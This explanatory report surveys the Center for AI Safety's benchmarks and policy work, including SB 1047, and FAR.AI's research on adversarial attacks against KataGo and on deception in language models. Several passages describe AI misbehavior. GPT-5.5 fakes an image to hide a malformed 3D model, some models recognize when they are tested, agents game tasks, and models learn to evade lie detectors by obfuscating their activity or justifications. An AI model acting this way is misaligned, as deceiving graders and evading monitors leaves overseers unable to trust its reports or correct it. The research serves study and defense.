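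The average project was therefore worth $600, but Scale AI reports a median of $200 and about 11.5 hours of work, so a few large commissions raise the average. An AI agent (a model that can use software and act over many steps) receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

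The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the top score is probably higher now.

Part of this rise came from a better test setup. The three newer models worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized each draft and sent it back for revision. The center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the others up to $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The figures are a fair estimate of what each model could do with good tools.

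Fable 5 had earlier scored 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The percentages imply that Fable 5 had passed 35 projects at that point and finished with 38. With 240 projects, a change in one result moves the score by about 0.4 percentage points.

Human judging is expensive, so the center also built an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models, whose true automation rate was 3.3%, then used it to grade newer ones. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%, but it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the 3D model is malformed. AI judges are bad at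 operating 3D software, as are the AI workers they grade.

The center also found that projects that take people longer aren't harder for AI on this benchmark, so a model's score doesn't show how long a job it can handle. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An agent could do very well on them and still be unable to replace a freelancer, who also has to work out what a vague client wants.

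### Do these tests speed up AI?

People who worry about the pace of AI development have reason to object to some of this work. Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index both give higher scores to more capable models, and developers like to advertise those scores. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's main intelligence index. Hendrycks told TIME in 2023 that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor", but public rankings give companies another thing to compete over.

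The argument for the tests is that governments and the public need to know what AI can do, preferably from someone other than the company selling it. The Remote Labor Index helps by giving people some warning about automation. Companies already have plenty of reasons to automate paid work, so the tests probably did not change the pace of progress much, though nobody has measured their effect. It is easier to defend the tests as a source of public information than as safety research.

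*Safetywashing* examined whether the objection also applies to benchmarks that claim to measure safety directly. The title refers to presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, including MMLU. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings and −100% means opposite ones. They counted any correlation below 40% as low.

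In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Resistance to misleading text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
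| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, is 81.5%. By that standard, TruthfulQA measures almost the same thing as the capability tests. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and announce that the model had become more truthful. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

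Two of the worst results were for benchmarks Hendrycks had helped create: ETHICS, which he developed at Berkeley with Song, Steinhardt and others, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that fool classifiers. Scores on ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-A probably measured something distinct when it was new, but models later got better at it as they improved generally.

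How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its questions. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 50% sure and is right half the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, so the Brier score makes the first look better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

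Relative mCE was meant to solve this same problem in 2019. Ren and colleagues point out that early robustness research had measures that controlled for capability, and that later work moved away from them. They doubt that good intentions are enough. One bias test included a set of questions only to check comprehension, yet Google DeepMind reported the results on those questions as a safety score.

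One limit of the study is that its models ranged from tiny to fairly large, which makes it easy for a general factor to dominate the rankings. The leading models of 2026 are much closer together, so the correlations among them could be lower. A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. If larger models do become more truthful, that is good news and a reason for researchers to work on other problems.

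WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous weapons and cyberattacks, and a model scores higher the less it knows. More capable models know more about almost everything, so the strong negative correlation between capability and score is expected. The test is most useful for checking whether a method of removing hazardous knowledge from a model has worked.

The study's weakest conclusion is that alignment theory, the attempt to identify current research problems by reasoning from distant dangers, is counterproductive. The correlations show that several existing tests measure alignment poorly, but they can't show that the theory behind the concern is wrong.

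### Separating honesty from accuracy

Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report every new benchmark's correlation with capability and look for properties that do not improve with scale. The center's clearest attempt to follow the second recommendation is *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which also has Ren as first author.

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. MASK first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true. It then pressures the model to say something else, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. An answer that contradicts the model's earlier belief counts as a lie. MASK scores the accuracy of the belief separately, so a model can be honest and wrong. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest.

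MASK is now one of six tests in the center's Risk Index, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The others cover dangerous biology questions, resistance to attacks, overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, and harmful or deceptive behavior in text games. The index includes none of the tests that had high positive correlations in the 2024 study. The Future of Life Institute also uses the center's benchmarks as safety indicators in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

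The Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although it led the center's capability rankings, so the index was measuring something besides general ability. Because the index averages scores for very different dangers, a model's refusal of every dangerous biology question could hide a bad score on honesty.

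Anthropic's safety audit of Opus 4.5 found signs that the model recognized when it was being tested, and some tendency toward dishonesty. A model that behaves better during tests will look safer on all six parts of the index. In September 2026 the center released CheatBench, which measures how often AI agents get a high score by gaming a task instead of doing it.

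## Center for AI Safety: the move into advocacy and policy

The Center for AI Safety was about a year old when it published the statement that made it famous, on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no action. Sixteen months later, the center had a sister organization with paid lobbyists, and the governor of California had just vetoed a bill that Hendrycks helped draft.

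### Twenty-two words

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few of them worked at the leading labs. Hendrycks wanted people at those labs to sign his statement too, so he left out remedies they might disagree about. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported his explanation that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message".

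The center first showed the sentence to a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The sentence then reached several big labs, where some employees signed it. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Roose counted more than 350 signatories at publication, and TIME counted more than 500 later in the year. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Several of the Berkeley professors around Hendrycks also signed. The press release lists Russell and Song, and the signatures on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Steinhardt's.

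People could sign a sentence this short for different reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier said soon afterwards that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not focused on the word "extinction". The long list of names is good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how likely extinction was or how it would happen.

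Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, soon shared the sentence and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it while proposing a global panel on AI like the UN's panel on climate change, ANSA (2023) reported.

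In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the whole statement that October and announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new models. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and promised not to rush into regulation. The statement probably made it easier for him to talk about extinction in public, but it's hard to credit the statement with the institute, because he had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce.

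Sunak argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously because so many of the biggest developers were warning about them. His argument depends more on warnings from Altman, Hassabis and Amodei than on those from any professor.

### A separate organization for lobbying

A US charity may lobby, but only up to a limit. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes a test that charities can choose, which sets the limit according to their size. For a charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its charitable purposes, the formula is:

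Lobbying limit = $225,000 + 5% × (spending − $1,500,000)

The center had an operating budget of about $7.2 million in 2024, according to Impala, so its lobbying limit would have been about $510,000. The limit rises with a charity's budget but never exceeds $1 million. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year period.

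The Center for AI Safety created its Action Fund in 2023 as a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that the IRS allows to lobby as its sole activity. Donations to it aren't tax-deductible, unlike donations to a charity. The fund's senior policy counsel told Pirate Wires (2024), a technology and politics publication, that the center set it up "partially" because the California state senator Scott Wiener had contacted them. The center also planned for the fund to lobby the federal government, since the fund's federal lobbying registration dates from September 2023.

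The fund spent $139,139 in 2023, then $2.39 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings. Most of it went to outside firms.

| Action Fund spending, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside lobbyists | $501,237 |
| Lawyers | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $765,098 |
| Staff | $570,202 |
| Everything else | $81,311 |

The outside lobbyists alone would have used up nearly all of the center's own limit, even without counting staff time spent on legislation. In practice, the center needed the second organization to lobby on this scale.

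The separation between the center and the fund is mostly legal. Hendrycks runs the center and is also the fund's unpaid president, working about five hours a week in that role. In 2024 the fund had four employees and two voting board members, only one of whom was independent. Its published filing omits the names of its donors.

### SB 1047

Most of the fund's early reputation comes from one bill, SB 1047, which Wiener authored. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the Action Fund as a sponsor, along with Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsors are outside groups that help a legislator write a bill and gather support for it.

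Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology's future. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, many of the specifics came from its three sponsors. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reports that Hendrycks himself played a big role in drafting it.

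The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, so it applied only to the largest developers. They would have had to assess whether their models could cause catastrophic harm and take precautions against it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, adds that the attorney general could have taken action against developers whose models caused such harm or threatened public safety. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

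Opponents objected that the bill put duties on the developer of a model, when the harm would usually depend on how somebody else used it. A developer might become liable for what customers did after modifying a model, which particularly worried companies that let anyone download theirs. Fortune (2024) also reported fears that the bill would hurt startups, strengthen the biggest companies and help China. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill".

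The $100 million threshold partly addresses the objection about startups, since hardly any could afford such a model. It addresses the liability objection less well, because a small company that builds on a large developer's open model is still harmed if the developer stops releasing it.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors promised to keep working on AI safety legislation.

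Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it keeps the vetoed bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It drops most of the provisions the industry had fought hardest, including those on liability for catastrophic harm. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, but the Action Fund was not. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, had moved to Encode by then.

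The center can claim some credit for SB 53, since the fight over SB 1047 laid the groundwork for it. But the law mainly requires companies to disclose their precautions, whereas SB 1047 would have held them responsible for whether those precautions were adequate.

### Gray Swan, xAI and Scale AI

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a security company that launched publicly that week and sells tools for testing AI models. The bill would have required developers to undergo audits, so the article argued that he stood to profit from a law his own organization was promoting.

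Gray Swan (2024) replied six days later. It took no position on the bill, said it was not an auditing company and never would be, and promised not to design products to meet the bill's audit rules. Hendrycks gave up his whole financial stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million.

Gray Swan's denial doesn't fully answer the charge. A company can benefit from a law without designing anything for it, since developers facing an audit would have more reason to buy security tools of every kind. Hendrycks's decision to give up his stake does answer the charge, at least as far as money goes. If the $20 million estimate is anywhere near right, he gave up a large sum, and someone motivated by money would have found it cheaper to stop supporting the bill. He can still be criticized for the timing,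 because he divested only after the article appeared.

Hendrycks's other outside roles, at Elon Musk's xAI and at Scale AI, pay almost nothing. He receives $12 a year and no equity from Scale AI, according to Goldman. He was still advising xAI in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025).

Before Hendrycks took the xAI job, the center's newsletter, which he edits, warned that a new AI company under Musk would increase competition and leave less time for safety. He then emailed an xAI engineer to ask about the company's safety plans, and their conversation led to the job. He told TIME that his graduate research had helped him get the post, and that he would rather advise a well-funded competitor than leave it without advice.

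A $12 salary leaves room for other motives, such as access and loyalty. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, which was useful to the center. Goldman suggested that Hendrycks's connection to Musk might help Scale AI with the incoming Trump administration. None of this proves that the center softened its judgment of either company.

### Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks told TIME in 2023 that competition between companies was "potentially a bit of a distraction" from competition between armies. He put the chance that an international AI arms race would end in catastrophe at 80%. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes ways for states to avoid it.

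By superintelligence the paper means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The central argument has five steps:

1. A state that gets superintelligence first could dominate every other state. It could also lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody.
2. Rival states would regard both outcomes as threats to their survival, so they would not wait for the project to finish.
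3. They have ways to stop it. They can spy on it, corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centers, which are large and hard to hide.
4. A government that is considering a bid for dominance knows this and expects sabotage.
5. It therefore holds back, and so do its rivals.

The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It recommends that states make the threat more predictable by telling each other what would trigger sabotage and by starting with the mildest forms, and that they build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Alongside deterrence, it calls for keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and for strengthening a country's own position, for example by making chips domestically.

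The difficulty lies mainly in steps 2 and 3. A rival's decision can be put as a simple comparison, in which it sabotages the project if

*q* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the project will soon succeed, *L* is what the rival would lose, and *C* is the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. In nuclear deterrence a state answers an attack that has already happened, and a missile launch is hard to miss. Under MAIM it has to act before anything has happened, on the basis of its guess about *q*. If the guess is too low, it waits too long. If it is too high, it may bomb a harmless data center and start a war.

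Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, made this their main objection. They doubted that governments could agree on a clear red line or recognize when a rival had crossed it. They also pointed out that developers can spread training across many sites or protect them better. Since *L* is enormous and sabotage gets harder with time, a nervous government would have good reason to strike early.

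Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the center, replied that governments would have some evidence, because AI companies are poor at keeping secrets from intelligence agencies and a project on this scale involves many people and a great deal of equipment. They also argued that the alternatives are worse, since an open race invites the same sabotage without agreed rules and a treaty would need a threat to enforce it.

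The reply is more convincing as a description of how states would behave than as a plan for keeping the peace. Major powers would probably consider sabotage if they believed a rival was close to permanent dominance, even if no one had named the policy. But the claim that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace depends on reasonably good estimates of *q*. The builders of AI models disagree widely about how soon superintelligence will arrive, and foreign spies are unlikely to know more than they do.

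### What the center publishes and supports now

The center explains its views to the public mainly through its newsletter and *AI Frontiers*, an online magazine it launched in 2025. The magazine publishes outside writers with differing views. In the autumn of 2026 it ran an article by Jim Shinn presenting deterrence as a starting point for cooperation between the US and China. It also ran an excerpt from a book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who thinks that stopping the AI race is entirely possible and that business interests are in the way.

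Hendrycks also writes for the magazine. One of his articles warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize total happiness, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Williams's attack on effective altruism appeared there in November. Open Philanthropy, the main funder associated with that movement, was once the center's largest known donor, so the magazine is willing to offend former supporters. The charge of being too close to AI companies is awkward for it to print because its founder has a job at xAI.

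The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has considerably changed how it describes its purpose. In its 2024 tax filing, it said its purpose was to reduce "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", a phrase close to the 2023 statement. By mid-2026 it described its purpose as maintaining US leadership in AI and protecting against national security threats. Its four priorities were American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, preventing malicious use, and American leadership in global cooperation on safe AI.

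A change of government in Washington is the most likely explanation, since the Trump administration has little patience for warnings about extinction. The new priorities also closely match *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they are hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's earlier warning that competitive pressure is the largest risk factor. More American chip factories might make the US less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, but they would also let American companies train larger models sooner.

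### Influence and neutrality

Supporters of the center's move into politics can argue that its research made people listen, and the argument has some merit. Hendrycks had spent years building tests that the labs used, and he knew many of the people whose signatures he needed. An unknown campaigner with the same 22-word statement would probably have collected far fewer signatures.

Scientific reputation helped SB 1047 much less. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell supported the bill, but it was opposed by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and by Andrew Ng, who had taught at Stanford and led AI research at Google. With eminent scientists on both sides, legislators and the governor had to decide on other grounds, and money and organized industry opposition mattered more.

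The opposite view is that an organization can't lobby for rules on AI companies and also be a trusted judge of their models. That worry is reasonable, because a group that warns of disaster has a motive to publish alarming results. The center never claimed to be neutral, though, and its 2023 press release already listed advocacy among its activities.

Its record so far gives little sign of this. In the first results of the Remote Labor Index, AI agents failed at nearly all freelance projects, a finding unlikely to cause panic. *Safetywashing* criticized benchmarks that Hendrycks had helped to create. Other researchers can also repeat much of this work and check the scores.

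Bias could enter more easily through choices that nobody can check in the same way, such as which dangers the Risk Index includes and how much each one counts. Readers should be more careful with those choices, and even more careful with the center's policy papers. It would also help if the Action Fund named its donors, as Transluce does, so that readers could check whether any companies the center ranks, or their investors, are paying for its lobbying.

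## FAR.AI: from a doctoral project on adversarial attacks to a research institute

As Stuart Russell's doctoral student at Berkeley, Adam Gleave studied adversarial policies in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. An adversarial policy beats one particular opponent by making it fail, without being good at the game.

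Most earlier attacks on such systems tampered directly with what the target saw, for example by adding noise to a camera image. Other road users can't do that to a self-driving car; they can only move around in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could beat the target just by moving around.

They used simulated robots that play simple contact games. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained these robots for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against versions of itself. Gleave and colleagues took one robot as the victim and stopped it from learning any further. Then they trained a new opponent, the adversary, with a positive reward for each win and a negative one for each loss or draw.

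Freezing the victim makes the attack much easier. In a two-player game, what happens next depends on both players:

next state = *T*(*s*, *a*, *v*)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the adversary's action and *v* is the victim's. A frozen victim picks *v* from *s* by a fixed rule, with some randomness, so it becomes part of the environment and the adversary has an ordinary one-player problem to solve. The adversary needed 20 million time steps of training, less than 3% of the victim's. Gleave and colleagues could observe the victim's actions but used nothing from inside its network.

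The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without any contact. To find out why, the team blinded the runner to the blocker by fixing the blocker's apparent position at a typical starting value.

| Games won by the blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

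Blinding the runner made it do worse against a normal blocker but much better against the adversarial one, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw. The adversary's unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls loses immediately. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, which worked very well against one victim but worse than normal play against two others. Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when the team attacked the retrained runner, they got a new adversary that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner.

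### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots may have been easy to beat simply because they were clumsy. Go was a better test, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search explores possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. The team estimated that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

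The attackers had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output but couldn't read its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program can do the same. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The training resembled the robot experiment. An adversary network started from random settings, played against a frozen KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network would lose every game against the full KataGo program, so the team started with an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

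The team's first adversary exploited something close to a loophole by getting KataGo to pass too early, then passing too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones in a large territory were enough to keep KataGo from scoring it. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting, so these wins were fairly weak evidence of a flaw in KataGo's play.

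The team then trained another adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place, which found a serious weakness. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. A human would easily see the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

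The adversary was just as effective with the passing rule switched off again:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points. They do suggest that search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions where it had gone wrong, and it chose a losing move in all five.

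Training the adversary took a lot of computing power, about 14% of what had gone into KataGo, although an earlier version was winning 94% of games at 4,096 visits after about half that much.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest available on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Others have since beaten several top programs the same way.

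The adversary itself transferred less well. Without retraining, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these few wins are remarkable for such a weak player. A novice on the team beat the adversary, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on the public server. No single ranking of playing strength can represent these results, because a beginner can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals.

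### Attempts at a defense

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began running a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon became almost useless. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more ambitious defenses. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which Wu had suggested misjudged large rings of stones because it judged groups too locally. Their new Go program used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and played at about the level of the best humans.

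They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defense | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All these attackers still used rings, but varied the ring's size or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. The programs seem to have learned to recognize particular rings rather than the general rule that a ring can be captured like any other group. Another attacker found a different weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search.

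The defenses made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defense at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any known attack took little computing. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much, so a faster way of generating them might eventually make a Go program secure.

### How far the Go result reaches

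The experiments are strong evidence that a system can be far better than humans on average and still fail badly when someone looks for its weak points. Go should have favored the defense, because attackers have a limited choice of moves and any protection against a winning strategy also makes the program a better player. More capable AI may therefore not become secure without extra work.

It is less clear how much the Go results apply to other kinds of AI. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Self-play is a plausible cause, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter strange positions. Language models learn mostly from human text, so they may have different weaknesses. FAR.AI's later paper *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) found that training language models on attacks made them much more robust, but that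 increasing their size alone did not.

The attackers also had a frozen copy of KataGo and could play against it as often as they liked. A company that runs its own model can limit suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appear. This is only partly reassuring, because Pelrine beat the bot on the public server without access to its neural network.

The result is about the reliability of AI systems, not their goals. It matters for alignment because developers often use one AI system to grade or monitor another. If the first system has weaknesses like KataGo's, the second could learn to exploit them during training.

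### From service provider to institute

Gleave's new organization began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. The original announcement, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, named four leaders: Gleave and Scott Emmons, both doctoral students at Berkeley; Claudia Shi of Columbia; and Ethan Perez, who had just finished a doctorate at New York University. FAR.AI now names as its co-founders Gleave and Karl Berzins, who was not among the original four.

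Berzins had been acting chief operating officer of an Australian navigation company, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Karl Berzins*. Another profile, *Josh Jacobson*, lists Jacobson as FAR.AI's interim chief operating officer in 2022 and early 2023. Berzins held that job by December 2023, so he probably took over daily operations that year, though he may have been involved earlier.

The fund offered researchers "a technical team as a service". It hired and managed engineers and lent them to safety projects for free. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also hired people for university groups, but the groups managed them.

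The fund always did more than serve outsiders. According to *Operations Manager* (2022), a job advertisement, it had the equivalent of six full-time staff and was mainly supporting the research of its four leaders. It was also trying out work with Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge. All the staff were contractors because the fund's arrangement with its fiscal sponsor didn't let it employ anyone directly.

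In its founding announcement, the fund was already recruiting engineers to search for weaknesses in KataGo. The resulting paper had authors from the fund, Berkeley and MIT, including Russell, and Gleave listed both Berkeley and the fund as his affiliations. Both Gleave and the research had left the university by the time of the 2024 paper on defenses, which had no Berkeley authors.

By the end of 2023 the organization called itself FAR.AI and did most of its research in-house. It had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 papers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It planned to try several research directions and expand the most promising. It still worked with outside researchers, but it now chose the agenda.

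### Deception and the security of deployed models

Much of FAR.AI's recent research is about detecting deception in language models. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Developers could then penalize the model during training whenever the probe detects these signs. The danger, much as in Go, is that training against a fixed detector may only produce a model that evades it.

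*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that models trained with a lie detector became more honest when the detector caught most lies, when they learned from answers collected in advance, and when a strong penalty kept them close to their original behavior. Under worse conditions, they learned to evade the detector.

In February 2026, *The Obfuscation Atlas* examined how the evasion works, using programming tasks on which a model could cheat. Some models changed their internal activity so that the detector no longer recognized the deception. Others wrote deceptive answers with justifications that got past the detector. According to the organization's home page, *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit*, combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model prevented both.

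FAR.AI reported another encouraging result in June 2026. In tests on the Llama and Qwen model families, undetected deception became less common as the models grew larger. This held only if the detector's training data covered the kind of material used in the model's later training. That is a serious limitation, since the Go defenses failed against attacks that differed from those in their training. In November FAR.AI released SynthDeception, a set of artificial scenarios for testing detectors on AI agents in many settings.

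Gleave also has a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences for a related project. His team will build models with hidden behaviors and then develop tools to find and remove those behaviors, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. Because the researchers plant the behaviors themselves, they will know what the tools should find. It will be harder to tell whether the tools can find behaviors that nobody planted.

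Other studies deal with persuasion. In one, GPT-4o was as good at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. FAR.AI also tests whether models will argue for extreme positions, such as support for terrorism. In February 2026 it found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro rarely did.

FAR.AI's research on deployed models is closest to Gleave's doctoral work. In July 2026 it launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which compares the safeguards of leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI has repeatedly found in its tests that attackers can get around the safeguards of several widely used models, though some models resist much better than others. The leaderboard came with a proposed minimum standard consisting only of defenses that some developers already use, so companies can't easily argue that it is impractical.

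The European Commission's AI Office has also chosen FAR.AI to lead a group studying whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *News*, FAR.AI's list of its activities, the group will supply threat models and benchmarks and assess leading AI models. The office will use the research to carry out the EU's AI Act, so FAR.AI has a more direct way to influence regulation than publishing a paper.

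### Workshops, an office and the Safe AI Forum

FAR.AI's main events are its Alignment Workshops, which introduce machine learning researchers to safety problems and possible collaborators. About 140 people attended the New Orleans workshop in December 2023, and more than 300 attended the one in San Diego two years later. FAR.AI scheduled both just before NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, when many academics would already be in town. It also held workshops in London and Seoul in 2026.

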